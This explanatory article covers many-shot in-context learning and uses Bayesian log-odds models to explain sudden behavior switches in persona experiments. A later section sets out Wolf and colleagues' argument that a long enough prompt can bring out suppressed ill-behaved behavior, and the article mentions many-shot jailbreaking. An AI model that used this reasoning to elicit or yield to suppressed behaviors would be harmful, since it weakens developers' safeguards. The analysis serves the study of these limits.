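# Bayesian evidence accumulation and sudden behavior switches in many-shot prompts

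## What happens to a language model's behavior as a prompt fills with examples?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text, called the prompt, by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers make lasting changes to its behavior through training, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into output. The prompt can also change its behavior, but only while the prompt is present. For example, a model given several English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will usually supply the French. In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

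Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example in the prompt, made up of an input and its output, and n is the number of demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and the paper's few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100. That number was limited by GPT-3's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which was 2,048 tokens. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognizes one it already saw in training.

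Context windows have since grown about five-hundredfold, and prompts have grown with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "many-shot in-context learning" for prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, though other researchers use the term from a few dozen upward.

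More demonstrations usually improve a model's performance, up to a point. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested a small Llama-2 model with an extended context window on five classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average. On one of these tasks, two much stronger models of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, improved at first but leveled off early. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) also reports shrinking gains, and sometimes a loss of accuracy in very long prompts. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) call the relation between performance and number of demonstrations the ICL curve.

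### One trait, many questions

The shape of the change is easiest to see when only two answers are possible. In 2022 Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer and colleagues published a large collection of test questions, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. It includes persona sets, each of which lists first-person statements that someone with a particular trait or outlook would or would not endorse. The traits include agreeableness, an interest in science and narcissism.

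Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used sets of 1,000 items, each asking the model whether a statement is something it would say. One set is for a persona that believes in moral nihilism, the view that nothing is really right or wrong. To use two invented statements in the style of that set, the persona would answer "Yes" to "Morality is a fiction" and "No" to "Some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them". "Yes" fits the persona in half the items and "No" in the other half, so a model that merely repeated the most common answer in the prompt would be right only half the time. A high score therefore requires the model to connect the answers with what the statements mean.

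The experimenter fills the prompt with n questions, each answered as a moral nihilist would, and adds one unanswered question. The model then assigns probabilities to "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and the experimenter records the probability of the answer that fits the persona. Bigelow and colleagues did this for 25 values of n between 0 and 128. At each value, they averaged the results over 100 random sequences of demonstrations, each with a random final question. A single prompt would give a noisy measurement because the choice and order of examples affect the answer. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, reshuffling the same demonstrations changed accuracy by 2 to 3 percent.

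With few demonstrations, the probability that a model gives the answer that fits them barely changes. As demonstrations are added, the probability rises steeply, typically fastest when it is near one half, and then levels off close to its maximum. The small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct goes through all three stages within 128 demonstrations.

The S-shaped curve partly reflects how the behaviors were selected. Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviors to which a model at first assigns a low probability but which it can carry out almost perfectly after 128 demonstrations or fewer. A trait that the model already expresses, such as an interest in science, starts at a higher probability and rises sooner, and there may be no slow start. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, begins to match the personas after only a few examples. The switch took many more demonstrations than for the personas in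 another task, where the model had to attach the wrong sentiment labels to financial news, following a fixed permutation. The S-shape is therefore common where a behavior starts out unlikely and ends up nearly certain, but there is no reason to expect the full curve elsewhere.

### The axis changes the picture

The same data can look quite different depending on how the horizontal axis is drawn. On a linear axis, every added demonstration takes up the same width. If the switch is over by the tenth demonstration and the axis runs to 128, the whole slow start and climb are squeezed into the left-hand margin, and the eye sees a jump followed by a long flat line. On a logarithmic axis every *doubling* takes up the same width. The step from 1 to 2 demonstrations gets as much room as the step from 64 to 128, and the early part of the curve opens out. (Zero has no logarithm, so Bigelow and colleagues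 plot the zero-shot result as though n were 0.6.)

A logarithmic axis can also make a curve look as if it starts slowly when it doesn't. As a hypothetical example, if the probability of the fitting answer after n demonstrations were n/(n + 10), it would be 0 with no demonstrations, 0.09 with one, 0.5 with ten and 0.91 with a hundred. This curve is steepest at the start and then steadily flattens on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is a symmetric S centered on ten. An S-shape on a logarithmic axis is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change. A flat stretch that also appears on a linear axis is harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale.

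### Probability, odds, log-odds and NLL

The choice of vertical axis matters more. If p is the probability of the fitting answer, the *odds* are p/(1 − p), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are zero when p is one half, negative below that and positive above it, and they have no upper or lower limit. The *negative log-likelihood*, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of p. It is large when p is small and falls toward zero as p approaches one.

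| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 6.91 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.01 |

The rows of this table are almost evenly spaced in log-odds, each between 2.2 and 2.4 above the last, but they are unevenly spaced in probability. The step from 0.001 to 0.01 is a gain of less than one percentage point, which would be invisible on most plots, whereas the step from 0.1 to 0.5 is a gain of 40 percentage points. The same change in log-odds changes probability much less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5.

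NLL shows changes clearly only for unlikely answers. For these, it is nearly the log-odds with the sign reversed, as the first two rows show, so it registers early changes that a probability plot hides. For likely answers, it flattens out just as probability does. When the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-odds gain 2.4 but the NLL drops by only about 0.1. This matters when comparing studies, because in the best-known work on many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues (2024) analyze their curves in NLL.

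Converting between probability and negative log-likelihood (NLL) works for a single answer but not for averages. If a model gives the answer that fits the examples a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.001 on another, the correct average probability is 0.45 and the correct average NLL is 3.51. But an NLL of 3.51 converts to a probability of 0.03.

### Bayes' rule

Log-odds are also the natural scale for evidence. Bayes' rule describes how a reasoner should revise the probability of a hypothesis when new data come in. Here the hypothesis is that a moral nihilist gave the answers in the prompt, and the alternative is that someone else did. In its odds form the rule reads:

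posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the prior odds that the speaker is a nihilist are 1 to 99, and the first answer is twice as probable from a nihilist as from anyone else, the posterior odds are 2 to 99. A second answer of the same strength makes them 4 to 99, provided the two answers are independent given whether the speaker is a nihilist.

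Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, multiplication turns into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

Each answer in this example adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, whatever the odds were beforehand.

Bayes' rule makes precise the "recognition" side of the question that Brown and colleagues left open. On this reading, training has given the language model many latent tasks and personas, which act as hypotheses about what might have produced a text, and the demonstrations shift probability among them. In Arora and colleagues' model of in-context learning, Bayes' rule sets the probability of each latent task, and the prediction for the next example is an average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues simplify further by setting the probability of an answer that fits a persona equal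 to the probability of that persona. This is convenient, but it is an assumption, because the model outputs only next-token probabilities, and its probability for a hypothesis can't be observed directly.

### Three things a study can plot

"The model's behavior" can refer to at least three different quantities, and the same model can seem to change gradually or abruptly depending on which one researchers plot.

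The most informative measure is the probability of an answer, read directly from the model's output as in the persona experiments. It captures the difference between 0.001 and 0.01, and it can be converted into log-odds. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reuses the persona questions, which cover traits such as agreeableness and an interest in science, and measures behavior directly as the log-odds of the fitting answer. This approach requires access to the model's token probabilities and works best when the possible answers are short and few.

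Where those conditions fail, a researcher can sample answers from the model and count the *share of sampled answers that fit*. Sampling draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so the share approaches the probability of a fitting answer over many draws, but with noise. The noise is worst during the slow start, when that probability is small. At a probability of 0.001, a hundred samples will contain no fitting answer about 90 percent of the time. Even at 0.01, the chance of seeing none is more than one in three. A plot of these shares can therefore stay at zero while the log-odds rise by more than two. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, scores one sampled answer for each pairing of a question with a set of demonstrations, and notes that the reported spread therefore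 includes sampling noise.

The third quantity is the *accuracy of the single most likely answer*. *Structured Prompting* (2022) defines the model's prediction as the candidate answer with the highest probability. For one yes/no question, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of the fitting answer passes one half. If that probability runs through 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 as demonstrations accumulate, the score runs 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, which hides every change except the crossing. Averaged over many questions, the score climbs more gradually because different questions cross the threshold at different values of n, so the width of the climb partly reflects how much the questions differ. With more than two possible answers, the threshold can be well below one half, because the remaining probability is split among several other answers.

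Accuracy can also rise because a model learns which answers are permitted, even if it gets no better at choosing among them. Bertsch and colleagues normally restricted their models to valid category names, but not the two strongest. At least part of those two models' improvement came from producing fewer invalid names.

A sudden jump in the probability of an answer may reflect a change in how the model responds to demonstrations, or it may result only from measuring the response as a probability. Suppose the probability of a nihilist answer barely moves over a long series of demonstrations, then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over the next handful. That is a rise of 4.4 in log-odds. If each earlier demonstration added as much to the log-odds as each of these, the model's pace never changed, and the conversion to probability created the jump. If the log-odds were flat before they rose, those few demonstrations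 had an effect that the earlier ones did not.

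## How can steady evidence produce a sudden switch?

The simplest Bayesian account compares a target hypothesis, here that a moral nihilist answered the questions, with the alternative that someone else did. Suppose the demonstrations are independent given the hypothesis, so that if we already knew what kind of person was answering, seeing some answers wouldn't help us predict the others. The log-odds of the target after n demonstrations are then the prior log-odds, b, plus the sum of the n log-likelihood ratios.

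Some demonstrations reveal more than others, but over a long prompt the differences largely cancel. If γ, the evidence rate, is the average log-likelihood ratio, then approximately

log-odds = b + γn

Converting this straight line to a probability gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + γn)))

This is the logistic function, whose graph is an S. The switch point is the value of n at which the log-odds reach zero:

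n* = −b/γ

A behavior that starts out unlikely has a negative b, so n* is positive. n* is large if the behavior starts out very unlikely or if each demonstration provides little evidence.

Subtracting b from the log-odds leaves the evidence accumulated so far. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) plots this quantity for models that see short pieces of evidence one after another. Each curve shows the change from the model's own forecast without evidence, so models with different priors can share one graph.

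### What sets the evidence rate

When the demonstrations come from the target, γ is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average, over examples drawn from the target, of the logarithm of each example's probability under the target divided by its probability under the alternative. It is zero if the two hypotheses predict exactly the same examples and positive otherwise, so evidence favors the true hypothesis on average, though a single example can count against it. For example, if a nihilist would give a certain answer 90 percent of the time and other people would give it 50 percent of the time, that answer adds 0.59 to the log-odds and the opposite answer subtracts 1.61. If the answers come from a nihilist, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.37 per answer.

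In the persona experiments, every demonstration fits the persona, so none counts against it. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat the prompt's likelihood under the persona as constant and assume its log-likelihood under the alternative falls by a fixed amount with each demonstration. This would make the evidence for the persona grow linearly with the number of demonstrations, but they discount it for longer prompts to match the data.

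An example that is strong evidence against one rival rule may be worthless against another. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a simple case. A prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris cannot separate "name the capital" from "name the largest city", because both rules give the same answers. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "name the capital". The paper also tested two Qwen3 models on naming the sport associated with a country. With eight demonstrations that several rules could explain, the larger model was right 20 percent of the time and the smaller model 16 percent. With eight that featured a distinctive national sport, they were right 60 and 56 percent of the time. These accuracies support the direction of the effect but do not measure γ.

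### A worked example

Suppose the target persona has a prior probability of 0.001, so b = −6.91, and each demonstration adds modest evidence of γ = 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. Suppose also, as Bigelow and colleagues do, that the probability of an answer that fits the persona equals the probability of the persona.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Odds | Probability | Most likely answer |
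|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 1 to 999 | 0.001 | Other |
| 5 | −4.41 | 1 to 82 | 0.012 | Other |
| 10 | −1.91 | 1 to 6.7 | 0.13 | Other |
| 13 | −0.41 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.40 | Other |
| 14 | 0.09 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.52 | Fits persona |
| 18 | 2.09 | 8.1 to 1 | 0.89 | Fits persona |
| 25 | 5.59 | 269 to 1 | 0.996 | Fits persona |

The first five demonstrations raise the probability by about one percentage point, while the eleventh through fourteenth raise it by 39 points. The most likely answer changes between 13 and 14 demonstrations, even though the fourteenth adds exactly as much evidence as the first.

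One more demonstration raises the probability by roughly γp(1 − p), which is largest, at γ/4, when p is one half. Here the fourteenth demonstration raises the probability by 12 percentage points, about 190 times as much as the first, which raises it by 0.06 points. Early on, the probability grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.65 per demonstration, but from a level too low to notice. Near the end, the probability of the other answer shrinks by the same factor per demonstration. The curve looks flat at the start even on a linear axis.

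### How sharp the switch can be

A common measure of the width of an S-curve is the distance over which it climbs from 0.1 to 0.9. Those probabilities correspond to log-odds of −2.20 and 2.20, which are 4.39 apart. If each demonstration adds γ to the log-odds, the climb takes 4.39/γ demonstrations. In the example, that is 8.8 demonstrations, from about 9.4 to 18.2.

The width does not depend on the prior, but the waiting time does. Dividing the width by n* gives 4.39/|b|, in which γ has canceled out. With γ fixed at 0.5, the numbers are:

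| Prior probability | b | Switch point | Width of the climb | Width ÷ switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 0.64 |
| One in a million | −13.82 | 27.6 | 8.8 | 0.32 |
| One in a trillion | −27.63 | 55.3 | 8.8 | 0.16 |

A rarer behavior switches later and, relative to the wait, more sharply. This sharpness increases slowly as the prior falls, since halving the ratio of the climb's length to the wait requires squaring the prior. A behavior with a prior above 0.1 has no slow start because its probability is already partway up the climb.

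On a logarithmic axis, how wide the transition looks depends on this ratio rather than on the width itself. Doubling γ halves both n* and the width, so the curve shifts left without changing shape.

The curve is smooth for any prior above zero. If n is measured in multiples of n*, the log-odds are |b|(n/n* − 1), and the curve approaches a vertical step as the prior approaches zero. A prior of exactly zero produces no switch, since no amount of evidence can raise it. The curve can also appear to jump because n comes in whole numbers. If γ exceeds 4.39, the climb from 10% to 90% takes less than one demonstration, so a study may find no intermediate values.

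The ratio makes the account testable. With constant evidence, a behavior that starts at a probability of 0.001 and switches at 100 demonstrations should take about 64 demonstrations to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. If it climbed within five, the formula would need a prior near 10^−38, which contradicts the starting probability. Averaging over prompts that switch at different points could not explain such a fast climb, because averaging makes the measured climb more gradual.

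### In-context learning as inference

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits the idea to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argued that training on long documents rewards a model for inferring a hidden "concept", such as the type of document, because this helps it predict the next word. For example, a biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" can trigger the same kind of inference, even though ordinary biographies seldom go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

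Their theorem concerns an idealized version of this. A random draw picks a concept for each training document, and a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unseen states and emits a token from each, generates the text. The concept fixes the probabilities of moving from state to state. The language model reproduces the resulting distribution perfectly. Xie and colleagues then assume that:

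- a separator token, such as a line break, comes only from states reserved for it, and no concept makes separators far more likely than another does;
- the way examples begin in the prompt is close to the way text continues after a separator in training;
- the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data;
- every concept has some prior probability, and the correct concept gives no step in the prompt a probability of zero.

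The last requirement is *distinguishability*. For every rival concept, the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over the tokens of one example must exceed the error from joining unrelated examples. If it does, each rival's weight relative to the correct concept shrinks exponentially with n, just as the odds against the persona do in the worked example. As n goes to infinity, the model's most likely answer becomes the one most likely under the correct concept.

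This theorem is weaker than the S-curve. It describes only the top answer in the limit, so it doesn't predict where the switch happens or how wide it is. Tong and colleagues give a rate. If the set of tasks is finite, the demonstrations are independent, and no two tasks generate identical examples, the gap between the model's probability and the correct one eventually shrinks at least exponentially with n, until only the error from the model's imperfect Bayesian inference remains. The task hardest to distinguish from the true one limits this rate.

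Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text from five concepts, then gave them prompts with 0 to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. Accuracy stayed flat when the training text contained only one concept, and the models failed on prompts from concepts absent from training. This is good evidence that a mixture of tasks in the training data *can* produce in-context learning. It is less informative about large language models, because their training data was not generated from a known list of concepts.

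### Why a rare behavior can still take over

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to behavior that developers try to suppress. It represents the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. The ill-behaved component has a small weight, which is its prior probability.

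Their main theorem has three conditions. The weight must be greater than zero. In text typical of the ill-behaved component, each further sentence must favor that component by more than some fixed average amount, however long the text already is. And the ill-behaved component must stay ill-behaved after any prompt, scoring below a set negative value on a scale from −1 to 1. Given these conditions, some prompt exists that brings the whole model's expected score below that value plus any chosen margin. In the notation used here, with γ now counted per sentence, the length that suffices is

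(1/γ) × (log(1/prior) + log(1/margin) + log 4)

The first term is almost exactly n*, because for a small prior log(1/prior) is nearly −b. The other terms add the length needed to go well past the switch point. Wolf and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the share of good behavior along such a prompt, a falling logistic curve centered on log(1/prior)/γ. Making a behavior a thousand times rarer lengthens the sufficient prompt by only 6.9/γ sentences. A long enough prompt can therefore in principle bring out a behavior with a low but nonzero prior, though a limited context window could prevent this in practice.

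For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/prior) at 18 to 30 and the evidence rate at 5 to 20 per sentence. At those values, the switch would come after one to six sentences, and the climb would take less than one sentence. The estimates are rough because nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models in their place.

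Training on human feedback may do more than lower a behavior's prior. Wolf and colleagues also estimated that the evidence rate was about five times higher in a chat model with this training than in a model without it. If this holds generally, the training makes a behavior rarer but also easier to recognize from each example. The lower prior would increase the number of examples needed to trigger the switch, while the higher evidence rate would reduce it. Wolf and colleagues leave the general claim as a conjecture.

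### What the simple formula takes for granted

The formula b + γn assumes few hypotheses, independent demonstrations, a fixed likelihood for each hypothesis, and behavior that follows belief. Real prompts fit each of these assumptions only loosely.

With more than two hypotheses, "someone else answered" is a mixture, and demonstrations rule out its members at different speeds. For example, a target with a prior of 0.001 might have two rivals, with priors of 0.9 and 0.099. If each demonstration moves the log-odds toward the target by 2 against the first rival and 0.3 against the second, the target's total log-odds rise by 1.63, 1.01, 0.51 and 0.34 over the first four demonstrations, and by close to 0.3 for each one after that. The total rises more slowly as the first rival becomes negligible, even though the evidence against each rival is constant. A curve that bends in this way therefore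 does not by itself show that the model is giving less weight to later examples.

If demonstrations provide independent evidence, their order should not matter, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. But when Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set, even though their small model was trained on text built to suit the theory. Repetition also breaks independence. Tong and colleagues point out that copying one instruction into every demonstration supplies no more evidence than stating it once. An unfamiliar instruction used throughout a prompt therefore adds a fixed penalty, like a lower b, that further examples can overcome. Using a different unfamiliar instruction in every demonstration adds a new penalty each time, which reduces γ.

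One test of this used a Qwen3 model and addition examples written with a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign. The model's probabilities for the correct digits jumped around at first and settled as examples accumulated. When the wrong sign varied from one example to the next, the probabilities still jumped around even with many examples, up to the maximum of 50.

If the likelihood is fixed, a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the fiftieth demonstration in the same way as to the first. Arora and colleagues use the strongest version of this assumption, deriving their formula for a prompt made of identical examples. The S-curve can still appear under weaker assumptions. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) includes a proof that requires each new example to count against every wrong task by a set amount only on average, given the examples before it. Wolf and colleagues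 allow the evidence per sentence to shrink as the prompt grows, provided that the total grows without limit. If the total leveled off, a sufficiently rare behavior would never take over.

The link between belief and behavior needs the most care. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a model reads a walk through an unfamiliar network and predicts the next step. The model sometimes names a valid step before it has learned the network and sometimes fails to name one afterward, so the paper adds a floor and a ceiling to the logistic curve. Half belief then corresponds to the midpoint between the floor and ceiling, which need not be a probability of one half.

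Equating the two also hides a tension in the worked example. In a strictly Bayesian model, the probability of the fitting answer is an average over both hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Before any demonstration, the alternative has nearly all the weight, so a starting value of 0.001 means that it almost never gives the fitting answer. A single demonstration of that answer would then add about 6.9 to the log-odds, not 0.5. To delay the switch until the fourteenth demonstration, the persona's prior would have to be around 10^−42, and the climb would take less than one demonstration.

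Under these assumptions, a model that starts at 0.001 and climbs gradually over a dozen demonstrations is updating much less on each one than Bayes' rule prescribes. Arora and colleagues allow for this with a fitted coefficient that multiplies n, which they introduced because examples span several tokens and differ in how informative they are. In the worked example, the coefficient would be about 0.07. Bigelow and colleagues fit b and γ directly to behavior, so γ already includes any such discount. A good logistic fit can therefore show that evidence builds up steadily without showing that the model gives each example its full Bayesian weight.

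## Does every example add the same amount of evidence?

With constant evidence, the hundredth demonstration adds as much to the log-odds as the first. Bigelow and colleagues drop this assumption. Their formula for the persona experiments is

log-odds = b + γn^β

where β is the growth exponent. If β is 1, this is the straight line again. If β is below 1, the evidence is *sublinear*: it keeps growing with n, but each demonstration adds less than the one before. The standard logistic function then converts the log-odds to a probability, as before. (The paper writes the exponent as 1 − α. In places it also puts minus signs in front of the log-odds, because there it uses a logistic function that falls as its input rises.)

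Since 1 raised to any power is 1, γ now stands for the evidence from the first demonstration alone. With β = 0.5, the total evidence grows as the square root of n, so four demonstrations provide twice as much as one, and a hundred provide ten times as much.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the switch point:

n* = (−b/γ)^(1/β)

With γ = 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, the two exponents give very different results:

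| Prior probability | Switch point, β = 1 | Switch point, β = 0.5 | Width ÷ switch point, β = 1 | Width ÷ switch point, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 84 | 0.96 | 1.91 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 191 | 0.64 | 1.27 |
| One in a million | 27.6 | 763 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| One in a trillion | 55.3 | 3,054 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Lowering the prior from 0.001 to one in a million doubles the distance the log-odds have to cover. That doubles the switch point if β is 1 and quadruples it if β is 0.5. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9, measured relative to the switch point, is also exactly twice as wide when β is 0.5 as when β is 1. In the earlier case of a behavior that starts at 0.001 and switches at 100 demonstrations, the climb would take about 127 demonstrations instead of 64. In principle, the starting probability and the relative width are enough to estimate β without knowing γ.

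### Where the discount comes from

Bigelow and colleagues start from constant evidence, then multiply it by a discount that shrinks as the prompt gets longer. They obtain the discount in four steps:

1. Assume that the NLL of the nth demonstration falls toward a floor as a power law, so that the part above the floor is A/n^α. Several studies had observed such power laws, including Anil and colleagues' work on many-shot jailbreaking.
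2. Add up this excess over all n demonstrations. If α is between 0 and 1, the total is close to An^(1−α)/(1−α).
3. Divide by n, the total for an idealized Bayesian learner that gets one unit from every demonstration. The result is the discount, which shrinks as n^(−α).
4. Multiply the constant-evidence total, which is proportional to n, by the discount. This gives γn^(1−α), so β = 1 − α.

The division by n in the third step cancels the multiplication by n in the fourth, leaving the sum from the second step. The exponent therefore comes entirely from the assumed power law, not from Bayes' rule. In effect, the derivation assumes that a demonstration adds evidence in proportion to how badly the model predicted it. Under Bayes' rule, an answer that is equally unlikely under both hypotheses is not evidence for either, although it is plausible that a model learns more from examples it predicts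 badly.

Researchers could test the derivation. If the NLL on a task falls with an exponent of 0.3, for example, the log-odds should grow with an exponent of 0.7. Bigelow and colleagues' procedure does not test this link, because it fits β directly to the probabilities.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) first worked out the discount for training, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on fixed sets of tasks. In the simplest setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of balls. The network receives a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next. It can do this by treating any mix as possible, or by memorizing the urns used in training and inferring which one the draws came from. With a moderate number of urns, the networks first behaved as if any mix were possible and later shifted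 to memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues also model this shift with log-odds. Memorizing starts with a penalty because it is the more complex strategy, but the evidence for it grows during training as N^(1−α), where N is the number of training updates. They reason that training uses data inefficiently, so N updates teach a network only as much as an ideal Bayesian learner would learn from a smaller "effective" number.

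With three fitted parameters, the model predicts the networks' outputs closely, accounting for 97 percent of the variance on average in networks trained on linear regression. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed the exponent, so that evidence grew in proportion to N, the predicted shift to memorizing came much too fast. This is good evidence of sublinear growth during training, but weaker evidence about prompts, because a network's weights do not change as it reads a prompt and the inefficiency of training may not carry over. Wurgaft and colleagues left sudden changes within a prompt to future work.

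### Three ways for evidence to grow

The sum in the second step of the derivation covers more than one growth rule. If α is 0, the excess NLL never shrinks and the evidence is constant per demonstration. If α is between 0 and 1, the evidence grows as a power of n. If α is exactly 1, successive demonstrations contribute A, A/2, A/3 and so on, and the total grows as the logarithm of n. Every *doubling* of the number of demonstrations then adds the same amount. (If α is above 1, the total approaches a ceiling, and a sufficiently rare behavior never takes over.)

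The next table compares the three rules, using β = 0.5 for the power of n. All three are set to have log-odds of −4 after one demonstration and to switch at 16. Probabilities are in brackets.

| Demonstrations | Constant per demonstration | Square root of n | Constant per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 (0.018) | −4.0 (0.018) | −4.0 (0.018) |
| 2 | −3.7 (0.023) | −3.4 (0.031) | −3.0 (0.047) |
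| 4 | −3.2 (0.039) | −2.7 (0.065) | −2.0 (0.12) |
| 8 | −2.1 (0.11) | −1.6 (0.17) | −1.0 (0.27) |
| 16 | 0 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) |
| 32 | 4.3 (0.99) | 2.2 (0.90) | 1.0 (0.73) |
| 64 | 12.8 (above 0.999) | 5.3 (0.995) | 2.0 (0.88) |
| 128 | 29.9 (above 0.999) | 9.8 (above 0.999) | 3.0 (0.95) |

If each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, each doubling of the number of demonstrations adds twice as much to the log-odds as the previous doubling. If evidence grows with the square root of the number of demonstrations, each doubling adds 1.41 times as much. In general, if evidence grows as the number of demonstrations raised to the power β, the factor is 2^β. As β approaches zero, this factor approaches 1, which corresponds to constant evidence per doubling.

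The rules look most alike on a plot of probability. At 128 demonstrations, constant evidence per example and square-root growth both give a probability that rounds to 1, although their log-odds differ by 20. Constant evidence per doubling is easier to recognize because its curve is a symmetric S on a logarithmic axis and approaches 1 slowly. The hypothetical curve n/(n + 10) from earlier follows this rule, with each doubling adding 0.69 to the log-odds. When each doubling adds 0.69 or less, the curve has no slow start on a linear axis.

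The growth rule matters a lot for rare behaviors. Suppose developers make the behavior in this table about a thousand times rarer, which lowers its log-odds by 6.9. With constant evidence per demonstration, the switch point moves from 16 demonstrations to 42. With square-root growth it moves to 84, and with constant evidence per doubling to about 1,900. Wolf and colleagues' result that suppressing a behavior lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it by only a fixed amount depends on later demonstrations adding as much evidence as earlier ones.

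The formula also does not reproduce the power law used to justify it. Under a power law with a floor of zero, the NLL shrinks by the same factor each time n doubles. In the square-root column, it shrinks by a factor of about 22 between 32 and 64 demonstrations and about 83 between 64 and 128. Of the three rules, only constant evidence per doubling produces a power law once the fitting answer is likely. Assuming a power law is therefore a reason to look for diminishing returns, but it does not establish the form n^β.

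### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the moral nihilism set and four others, which covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the tests on two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

Their 25 values of n include every whole number from 0 to 8, then are spaced increasingly far apart. They also varied activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations to make a behavior more or less likely. Combining each n with 29 steering strengths gave 725 average probabilities for each pairing of a model with a persona set. They fit all 725 with four parameters: b, γ, β and a steering coefficient.

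Many of those averages lie on the final plateau, where the probability is close to 1 and gives little information about how it rose. Bigelow and colleagues kept the plateau from dominating the fit by grouping the values of n into 15 bins on a logarithmic scale and giving less weight to each value in bins that held more of them.

The correlations below compare the measurements with predictions for data that they left out of the fit:

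| Model or task | Probabilities | Switch points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Traits the model already tends to express | 0.87 | – |
| Sentiment with flipped labels | 0.96 | – |

The result for flipped labels is encouraging because that task has nothing to do with personas and the switch comes much later. The formula does worst on traits that a model already tends to express. Bigelow and colleagues note that belief can rise more sharply or level off earlier for these traits. The correlation may also be lower because the probabilities are all fairly high to begin with, which leaves less variation to predict, so errors of the same size reduce the correlation more.

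The text gives no fitted values of β, so the study supports a formula that allows diminishing returns but doesn't show how strong they are, or whether they differ between personas and models. Without these values, it is also hard to explain differences in the switch point. Llama-3.1-70B could switch faster because it starts with a higher prior, gets more evidence from the first demonstration or discounts later ones less. In Llama-3.1-8B, narcissism switches later than the other personas and responds less to weak steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the examples carry a weaker signal of that trait, which would mean a lower γ.

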